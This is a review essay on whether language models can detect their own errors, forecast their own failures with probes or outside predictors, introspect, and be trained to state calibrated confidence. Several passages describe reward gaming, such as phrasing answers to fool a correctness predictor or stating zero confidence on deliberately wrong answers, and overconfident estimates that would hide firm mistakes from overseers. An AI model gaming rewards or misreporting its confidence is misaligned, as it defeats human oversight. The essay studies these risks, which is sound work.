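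A model should confirm its answer when the answer is right, so the 90% figure alone does not show that the checks fail. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence. If 80% of a model's first answers were right, a gain of two points would mean that reflection had reduced its errors by a tenth.

Checks made during the reasoning seem more useful. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps in 1,260 reasoning records depend on one another. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per record and a complete answer about six times. When they explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one and more likely to lead to the correct final answer. Most wrong steps did not feed into the final answer. Kang's study started counting only after the first answer, so it would have missed these earlier corrections.

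The errors that remain after this process are harder for the same model to catch. Lu's team asked 37 models to judge finished solutions and measured how much more often the accepted solutions were right than solutions in general. If a model solves 60% of problems and 66% of the solutions it accepts are right, its gain is six percentage points. Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging solutions from a different model family. Reasoning training made Qwen models better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

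This does not necessarily mean that the training damaged their judgment. A model that checks as it works has already removed many of the errors it can recognise, so a larger share of the errors left in its finished solutions are ones it cannot recognise. This problem would arise every time in a loop where the same model has to approve its own work.

Repeating the attempt may not expose errors either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which kept each model's parameters the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one maths test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Agreement between attempts is therefore weaker evidence against an error on the problems a reasoning model still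 gets wrong. However, reasoning also left fewer such problems, and a majority vote over eight attempts still removed about a quarter of the remaining maths errors, with or without reasoning.

### Why models miss their own errors

Tsui blames the blind spot on training examples that rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. The typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on" in five ordinary collections of training answers, but 30 in one collection of reasoning models' output and 170 in another. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the two reasoning-model collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about maths, but the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably learned a general habit of correction. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also found that small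 models detected and corrected more errors after training on verification.

However, such training can also raise accuracy by improving a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions with either one candidate answer or six, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on six candidate answers raised scores by about four points more than training on one. Later corrections contributed only 0.3 points of that gain, and the rest came from better first answers.

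A second explanation is anchoring, in which a model that has seen a plausible solution tends to repeat the same reasoning. *SVSR* (2026) found that models checking an answer by solving the problem again were strongly biased towards confirming it. Assuming the answer was true and looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts, though fewer correct ones overall. Lu's team also found that models accepted more wrong solutions from other models whose solutions resembled their own. But similar models may also lack the same knowledge, so this result does not show whether anchoring or missing knowledge was the cause.

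In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answering questions about medical images favoured their own answers, on average more strongly when those answers were wrong. A general preference for their own work would not explain this difference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts, using corrections that a program had confirmed were right, and found little or no resistance.

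Models probably make many factual errors because they lack the relevant knowledge, and checking a fact usually requires that same knowledge. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) had models draft an answer, write questions to test its claims, answer those questions separately and revise the draft. For the formation energies of materials, the error rate was only slightly lower with this procedure (29.5%) than without it (31.3%), but tools that looked up the values did reduce errors. By contrast, anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid against the rules without being able to solve the puzzle. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more in logic and maths than in factual recall, although models gained little from checking their own work on any task.

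In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble finding the first mistake in a student's solution even when they were also given a correct solution. To locate the error, they still had to work out where the two solutions diverged and whether the student's step was wrong or just different.

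## Experiments that read internal states and compare outside predictors

Even when a model overlooks a mistake in its own text, its activations may differ between problems it will fail and problems it will solve. Researchers look for that difference with probes, small classifiers that predict success from the activations. A probe can make its prediction before the model starts writing, early enough to skip an attempt that is likely to fail.

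### Forecasts from activations

Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's question to show that the model's turn has begun. Once the model has processed these markers, it has read the whole question but written nothing. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used the activations at this point to forecast success on maths and coding problems:

1. The model answers each question several times, and the researchers record the share of right answers.
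2. They save the activations at one marker in one layer of the network, a list of thousands of numbers.
3. They fit a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum z predicts the share of right answers. If they want the probability of a single success instead, they fit the weights to 1 / (1 + e^−z), which always lies between 0 and 1.
4. They repeat this for every layer and marker, keep the version that predicts best on questions set aside for the choice, and use Platt scaling to correct its probabilities.
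5. They test that version once, on new questions.

One set of about 4,000 problems came from a mathematics competition for American school students, so the team knew how hard students had found each one. The probes predicted the students' order of difficulty well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They were worse at predicting how often the model itself solved each problem, with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64.

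Part of this difference may come from noise in the measured success rates. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which had the lowest correlations, answered each problem only five times, so its measured success rate could be off by a lot. Student difficulty was also easier to predict from the wording of the problems. A simple predictor that used only the words in each problem reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 for student difficulty, but only 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate. Predictors that used the activations improved on it slightly more for the model's success rate than for student difficulty.

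Still, a model that represents human difficulty more clearly than its own could easily confuse the two, and in Kelly's test, tasks that were harder for humans tended to be easier for the model.

The probes became less accurate as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The table shows how well three predictors separated successes from failures on maths problems, where success means that the most common of five answers was right:

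| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe | AUROC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

A long chain of reasoning leaves more room for errors after the probe has made its forecast. The words-only predictor's score also fell by 0.10, which suggests that the few remaining failures depended less on the question. But the non-linear probe, which can use combinations of activations, still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information remained. The figures are averages over three tests, one of which, AIME 2025, has just 30 problems. GPT-OSS-20B failed two of them at high effort, too few to measure discrimination reliably.

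Even imperfect forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi's team trained a separate probe for each of five options, two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. For each question, a program chose the option with the highest value of

p − λc,

where p is the forecast chance of success, c is the option's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. With λ = 0.2, a cheap model (c = 0.1) with a 90% chance scores 0.88 and beats an expensive one (c = 1) with a 95% chance, which scores 0.75. If the cheap model's chance is only 40%, it scores 0.38 and the expensive model wins.

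On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it cut the cost by about a third. On easier school problems, the program picked a small maths model that got 94.5% right for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 94.4% right for $2.40. Average scores would have been enough to make that last saving, without forecasts for individual questions.

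### What the visible text already gives away

A probe is useful only if it predicts better than the text of the question or the answer. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on two small models with BERT, an older language model trained to predict success from the text alone. Half the problems in each test ended in success, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before the model wrote anything, the probes were right 60% to 76.4% of the time. BERT was right 53.5% to 69.1% of the time, and the probes beat it by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. On the test with the best probe, BERT was right 69.1% of the time, so it achieved most of the probe's improvement over guessing.

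Simpler features can predict success better than a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models with up to 8 billion parameters write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. When answers were graded by keyword matching, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for a probe. When two leading models graded the answers more carefully, the visible features led by 12 to 13 points for a model with 4 billion parameters. These small models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is easy to see without reading their internal states. Before the model wrote an answer, four features of the task, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, also predicted success better than every probe on problems of an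 unfamiliar form.

In the same paper, a probe did far better than the model's answers on another task. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from its training. Comparing the words in the premises and conclusion reached only 0.759.

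The model's output already contained most of that information. The gap between its next-word probabilities for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but "yes" was always more likely, so, as with Forecaster B, every value fell on the same side of the cut-off despite the good ranking. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt. However, the right cut-off depended on the wording of the question, so a correction fitted to one prompt worked less well on another.

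The probe's advantage over the next-word probabilities shrank from 0.076 for the smallest model to 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. On tasks like these, a developer who can see those probabilities might gain little from a probe. The tasks were artificial, and no one has shown that the result holds for much larger models or for long agent runs.

### Information that outsiders lack

Privileged self-knowledge is information a model has about its own success that an outside predictor cannot obtain. Researchers can test for it by having a second model predict the first model's results and checking whether those predictions are less accurate than the first model's own.

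Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared Llama3-70B's predictions of its own success with another model's, using questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on the same set of about 10,000 records of Llama's successes and failures. Each model then predicted, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer new questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

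So Llama showed no advantage in predicting itself, but this comparison could easily have missed a small one. Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would have scored about the same as both models. When the researchers also showed the two models Llama's answers, Qwen was better than Llama at telling which were right. Qwen scored 83.5% on MMLU, so it probably knew more of the correct answers, and this seems to have helped more than anything Llama could tell about itself.

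In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's activations do. They used Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and another on Gemma's activations as Gemma read the same question. They scored the probes by AUROC, which a probe cannot raise by giving every question the same forecast. Over the full set of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

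Ashuach's team suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage for a model's own activations. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed therefore also predicts fairly well whether Llama will, even if it contains nothing specific to Llama. The team then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's did in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they showed no such advantage on maths questions.

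This pattern makes sense if the private information is about what a model remembers. Two models trained on different text may differ in whether they remember the capital of a small province, and you can't tell from the question which one does. But you can mostly tell how difficult an equation is by looking at it. Consistent with this explanation, the factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, where earlier research had found signs of models retrieving facts.

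The advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. When they added a larger model to the comparison, most of the gains in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034. On one set of trivia questions, where private information should matter most, their figures imply that the three original models' own activations had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, and below 0.6 even in the best layer, when guessing would score 0.5.

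The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will succeed, that signal is misleading about Llama on every question where the two models' results differ. However, the same disadvantage applied in maths, where no gap appeared.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Xiao and colleagues averaged over all questions, and Ashuach and colleagues also found no reliable advantage when they did the same. If private information made a model's predictions five percentage points more accurate on the 20% of questions where models disagree, their overall accuracy would rise by only one point. A small private signal also fits the weak effect Ackerman found in the Delegate Game. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, so it is unclear whether a model's chances of repairing a program depend more on recall, as in trivia, or on the visible structure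 of the problem, as in maths.

### Can a model report on its own activations?

Some researchers study privileged self-knowledge by asking models about their internal states. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a model's report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than what a third party could find out using the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models reasoned about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but still fail to meet this one.

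In the best-known experiments, researchers plant a concept inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and tested whether the model noticed. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best and could sometimes name the concept, though Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report stronger evidence. In their experiments, models detected a moderate share of planted concepts across a range of prompts and never reported one when none had been planted.

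Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by noticing that something is odd, because every unusual state in that test was one the experimenter had tampered with. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without tampering with its activations. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two apart.

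They also repeated an experiment in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels to be unrelated to the meaning of the input, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

In the review *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran experiments with planted concepts on a wide range of models and described the results as "fairly messy". Other explanations accounted for much of what had looked like introspection. Only developers can run these tests on the models most likely to be capable of real introspection, so Shiller puts the burden on those companies to show that their models are different.

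Even if a model could reliably detect planted concepts, that would be little evidence that it can predict its own failures. Its activations may not be unusual when it recalls the wrong date or misinterprets a specification, so it may have nothing to detect.

### Predictors built from past results

Because models have so little private information about their own success, an outside predictor loses little by ignoring the model's opinion and learning from results. Xiao's team trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records from eight models. Each record contained a question, the name of the model, its answer and whether the answer was right. This predictor did better than ones trained on the records of a single model, by an average of 2.22 percentage points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's own results better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on those results, with an AUROC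 of 0.867 against 0.835. The shared predictor had eight times as many records to learn from, which may account for much of the gain.

The predictor also beat the much larger Llama3-70B at judging Llama's own answers, with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584, although Llama was not trained to do this. The predictor seems to have relied mostly on general features of correct answers. In a version that received only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

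Other predictors make their forecasts before the model attempts the task. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such predictors, called assessors. It contains question-by-question results for 38 open models and three versions of GPT-4o. Assessors learn from some of the results on one test, and the benchmark then scores them on the rest and on a second, unseen test. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people barely beat random guessing at predicting which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly.

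PredictaBoard measures the largest share of tasks a user can accept, starting with those the assessor rates highest, while keeping the model's error rate below a limit such as 5%. In the ten-task example, Forecaster B would let a user accept three tasks, or 30%, with no errors. Forecaster A rates all ten tasks the same, so the user would have to accept all of them, including seven failures, or none. By this measure, a weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one if its failures are easier to predict.

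A predictor needs a way to compare very different kinds of task before it can forecast success on them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates any task on 18 scales for the knowledge and kinds of thinking it requires. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with every question rated on all 18 scales. Researchers run a model on these questions, measure how its success falls as the rating on each scale rises, and use the pattern to forecast results on new tasks.

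Suppose a model solves nearly all tasks rated 3 or below on one of the scales and almost none rated above 4. A forecast based on these ratings would give it a low chance of solving a task rated 5, and an overseer could see why, whereas a probe's weighted sum of activations would not show the reason. But such ratings cannot predict every failure. For example, the close variants in Kelly's test would get almost the same ratings, yet a model that failed one often solved the others.

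### What an outside record adds to an improvement loop

Models seem to remember little about their own performance. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes a quick experiment in December 2026 in which recent Claude and OpenAI models estimated their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. Recent models tended to underestimate themselves, and they barely changed their estimates after getting the chance to search the web and test themselves with code. Training a model to predict its results helps mainly on questions similar to the training data. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) found that on unfamiliar questions, the trained confidence of ten open models tracked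 how consistent their answers were, not how accurate.

If a model lacks a record of past outcomes, a loop can store one outside it. Xiao's team found that a larger model could use such a record even without further training. When Qwen3-32B was given five similar past cases and their outcomes while judging Gemma's answers, its AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit.

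An outside predictor also stays the same when the loop changes the model. If an update makes the model more confident but no more capable, the model's own forecasts of success will rise, while a forecast based on the task and past results will not. However, the outside forecast will also miss real improvement until new results come in.

Records from other models can fill some of that gap. The shared predictor was trained without any results from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, but it predicted whether their answers were correct at least as well as predictors trained on each of them, with AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.877. Every accepted change in a loop also creates a model that the predictor has no results from, usually one much closer to its predecessor than Phi-3-mini is to the models in Xiao's records.

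Calibration gets worse on new kinds of task. On trivia questions, the predictor trained on MMLU still ranked answers as well as one trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Refitting its probabilities to 5% of the trivia data, about 700 graded answers, reduced this to 0.031. That many answers are easy to collect for trivia, but too many for a loop in which every result takes a full training run. Such a loop could still use the ranking to choose what to run next.

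A predictor that reads the model's answers can also be misled by their phrasing. Xiao and colleagues found that an answer's phrasing, as well as its content, helped their predictor judge whether it was right. If training rewarded a model for answers the predictor rated as likely to be right, the model could learn to phrase its answers like right ones without getting more of them right. A probe trained together with the model has a similar weakness, because training can change the activations it relies on.

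Pacchiardi and colleagues bar assessors from using the model's outputs partly for this reason. The drawback is that an assessor that sees only the task gives the same forecast for a good attempt and a bad one. Its forecast can help a loop decide which tasks to try, but finding out whether an attempt worked still takes an external check.

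## Training models to forecast their own success

Developers can also use external checks to train a model's own estimates. The model attempts tasks and states its chance of success on each one. Developers then check the results automatically and use reinforcement learning to reward estimates that come close to the outcomes. With enough tasks, the model should learn to give lower estimates on the kinds of task it tends to fail.

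### Rewarding the answer and the estimate together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong and states its confidence q. Its reward is

Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. With 30% confidence, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses only 0.09.

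Without the first term, the model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With both terms, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², so an answer more likely to be right always gets a higher reward on average. Some other scoring rules that reward honest estimates would not work here. If the reward at stated confidence q were 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

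The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, or on maths problems. For comparison, they trained other copies with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward:

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary reward: ECE / AUROC | RLCR: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.03 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
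| Maths | Maths | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.10 / 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other tests | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.60 |

RLCR reduced accuracy on the subject the model was trained on by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement in calibration could have come from the model learning how often it is right overall. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward, but always stating 62% confidence, the RLCR model's overall accuracy, would have scored 0.24.

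The written analysis improved calibration only a little. Without it, the ECE of the RLCR model on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR may partly have taught the model to report information it already had. On HotpotQA, the probability that the ordinarily trained model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly found that a model's activations seemed to contain a signal of correctness before any calibration training. But on maths, the probability of the answer's words had an AUROC of only 0.52, so reporting that probability could not have produced RLCR's AUROC of 0.67.

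The researchers also trained a second model to judge the ordinarily trained model's answers. On familiar subjects, this judge did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and better on maths, with an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR did better on unfamiliar tests, by 0.03 to 0.10, but its confidence there was still often too high. When the RLCR model gave several different answers to one question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

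### Larger models, and forecasts that stop varying

RLCR's estimate comes after the answer, too late to help a system choose which tasks to attempt. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, compared estimates made before and after reasoning, using models with 7 and 30 billion parameters trained on maths problems. The results for the larger model on new maths problems were:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
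|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.166 |
| RLCR, estimate after answering | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.110 |
| Forecast before reasoning | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 |
| Both, scored on the later estimate | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 |

RLCR worked even better on this model than on the smaller one, where its AUROC was 0.75. The model trained only to forecast had almost the lowest ECE in the table, but its forecasts predicted which problems it would solve no better than guessing. Training had made it very close to Forecaster A. It solved 82.8% of the problems, and always forecasting 82.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.142, almost the same as the model's.

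This can happen because the model tries each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more reward than the others. The target for each forecast is the share of these attempts that succeed, so it is the same for all of them. If the model forecasts 80% every time, every attempt earns the same forecast reward, and training doesn't push the forecast towards any other number. Finlay and colleagues avoided this in the combined version by training the forecast alone at first, while it still varied. They scored that version only on its later estimate, so the table doesn't show whether its forecasts became useful.

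*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in estimates made after answering. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen confidence values that the model already produces, so a model that nearly always writes 95% will rarely earn a reward for writing 40%. The paper proposes first training the model on examples with a wider range of values.

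The larger model still misjudged its chances of success on unfamiliar subjects. After maths training with both estimates, the 30-billion-parameter model ranked its answers to ordinary trivia questions well, with an AUROC of 0.86. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it answered only 5% correctly and had an ECE of 0.40, whereas stating 0% confidence for every answer would have given an ECE of 0.05.

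Calibration training can also reduce accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the 30-billion-parameter model got 60% right after ordinary training on maths and 43% after RLCR, though the version with both estimates got 58%. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that accuracy also fell on the subject the model was trained on. Qwen3-8B answered 74.5% of science questions correctly after training with the ordinary reward and 65.8% after RLCR.

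The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that a confidence reward greatly reduced ECE in models from 1.5 billion parameters up to that size. The method has therefore worked across a twentyfold range of sizes, but leading models are much larger and train on far more kinds of task.

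### Scoring every step of an agent's run

Hathidara applied the same idea to agents. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the Brier rule scores each of these estimates against the final outcome. If the attempt fails, the agent can earn a high reward for having stated low confidence at an early step, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong by then.

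Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. The table compares the agent's confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output:

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC from step number and output length |
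|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The simple predictor won in two of the three environments, even though it used no information about the task or the agent's progress. Step number helps predict failure because failed attempts tend to last longer. If successful attempts end within ten steps and failed ones run for 50, every step after the tenth belongs to a failure. A predictor that lowers its estimate of success with each step will then rank most pairs of steps correctly, but an overseer would learn little from it early in a run, when stopping the agent would save the most work.

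Hathidara then removed the part of the agent's confidence that step number and output length could explain. What remained had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training, so the agent had learned more than these two cues. Some of this information was available without training, since a measure of how concentrated the untrained agent's next-word probabilities were had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.59 and 0.81 after the same adjustment. Training gave a clear advantage over this measure only in TextWorld. The WebShop figures are uncertain because the test recordings contained only about 20 steps from successful attempts.

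### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Even after this adjustment, an agent's confidence may rank steps well because the agent recognises which tasks are easy, or because it recognises which attempts are going well. To separate these explanations, Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, where it could try each task several times, and then restricted which steps to compare. Comparing average confidence across tasks shows whether the agent recognises easy tasks. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes differences in difficulty, and comparing them at the same step number also removes any clue from how far along the attempt is.

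The ranges below cover four versions of the reward:

| Steps compared | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|
| First step, all tasks | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| First three steps, all tasks | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| First three steps, averaged by task | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| First three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Same task and same step number, whole run | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

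Training helped most clearly at the first step. In a check on 64 tasks using its most likely output, the untrained agent put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step on every task. It began to distinguish between the tasks only after some feedback from the environment, whereas the trained agent did so beforehand.

Training did not measurably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. These comparisons use only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both good and bad attempts before and after training, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. In TextWorld, training did improve this ability in the early steps, but the AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

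The fall in calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 is weak evidence of either ability. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted longer, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054 was close to the roughly 0.05 it would have scored by always forecasting the base rate.

Before training, 49% of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident belonged to successful attempts. After training, 56% to 66% did. An overseer could therefore let the agent continue when its confidence is high and check its work otherwise. But if the overseer used average early confidence to pick the more promising half of the tasks, the success rate would be about 35%, slightly below the 36% for the untrained agent. Training would help more with a decision at the first step, when the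 untrained agent's confidence is almost useless for predicting success.

An improvement loop could use such an agent to avoid hopeless tasks, but not to choose the best of six attempts at one task. A larger agent, with 14 billion parameters, gave no clearer result. Its overall AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance.

### A question answered wrongly every time

Yax and colleagues examined what models learn from this kind of training. They trained ten small open models to forecast their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic, using a probe and small adjustments to the model. They kept whole topics out of the training data, so a model trained on surgery and psychiatry might be tested on eye diseases.

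On these new topics, the average correlation between forecast and true accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of the rise may come from a change in forecasting method, since the first figure is for stated confidence and the second is for the trained probe. More importantly, a forecast can correlate well with accuracy while measuring something else.

Here, accuracy means the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency means how strongly its probabilities favour a single option, right or wrong. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Consider three questions with four options each:

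| What the model does | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the right option | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses evenly among all four | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always picks the same wrong option | 0 | 1 |

A forecast based on consistency would be high for the first question and low for the second, which is useful. But it would also be high for the third, where the model is certain to fail. If practice questions were selected by forecast, the third question would be skipped as already mastered, and an overseer who reviewed only low-confidence answers would never see it.

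On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts for new topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high forecasts for many questions it reliably got wrong, and no forecast fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly. In arithmetic, its forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

This difference probably reflects how closely the test questions resembled the training data. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplication, and the training data included harder multiplication and easy addition. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the forecasts again tracked consistency. Across all subjects, forecasts were closer to accuracy on questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency on other questions.

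Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn to judge how settled their own answer is, which works on any subject, and also learn their past success rate on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could. Consistency appeared early in training, while accuracy appeared later and stayed limited to similar questions.

If this is right, training would help a model recognise what it does not know, but would help it recognise a firmly held mistake only if its graded results included similar mistakes. An outside predictor trained on those results could also learn to recognise such mistakes. The models in the experiment answered questions without reasoning, so it does not show whether agents would learn to recognise gaps in their knowledge or firmly held mistakes. Reasoning might expose some mistakes, but Althoubi found that it makes wrong answers more alike, which suggests that consistency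 could also be a misleading sign of correctness when models reason.

### When the model changes

In an improvement loop, trained estimates have to remain accurate after further training. None of these studies tested this directly, which would require training a model to estimate its success, training it further without confidence rewards, and measuring how much of the improvement in its estimates remained.

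Related experiments suggest the gain could easily be lost. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning usually made stated confidence less accurate on a test of common misconceptions, raising the Brier score by 14.7 points out of 100 in one case. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that several kinds of confidence score could change considerably after a single pass through the training data. The best score to use also changed during training, so a developer could not rely on one chosen at the start.

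Some training methods also directly teach a model to state high confidence. Zhang and colleagues studied a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see extra information, such as the solution. Seeing the solution justifies the copy's confidence. The model learns to imitate the copy's confidence as well as its reasoning, but will not have the solution when it is in use. After one version of this training, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 99.6% on tasks that required software tools and solved 67.6% of them.

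In all eight comparisons reported by Zhang and colleagues, such training raised accuracy by more than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed, though it remained large. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the training as worsening overconfidence. In related models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, average confidence after this training was close to 100% at every size.

To fix this, they had the model attempt each task several times without the extra information and used its success rate as the training target for confidence. On the tool tasks, overconfidence fell from 32 percentage points to slightly below zero, but expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.23.

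Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and then on chemistry. On chemistry questions, the model had an ECE of 0.126 when both stages included the corrected confidence values, and 0.513 when neither did. A model can therefore be well calibrated after learning a second subject if the training includes new estimates of its success. A model trained only on tool use had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry, even with the corrected values.

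The two signals that Yax and colleagues found may change differently when a model is updated. Suppose a model has learned to forecast a 40% success rate on a certain kind of problem, and an update raises the actual rate to 70%. A forecast based on past results would now be 30 percentage points too low. A forecast based on consistency might adjust by itself, since it reflects how consistent the updated model's answers are, but it would still miss any mistake that the update had made more consistent.

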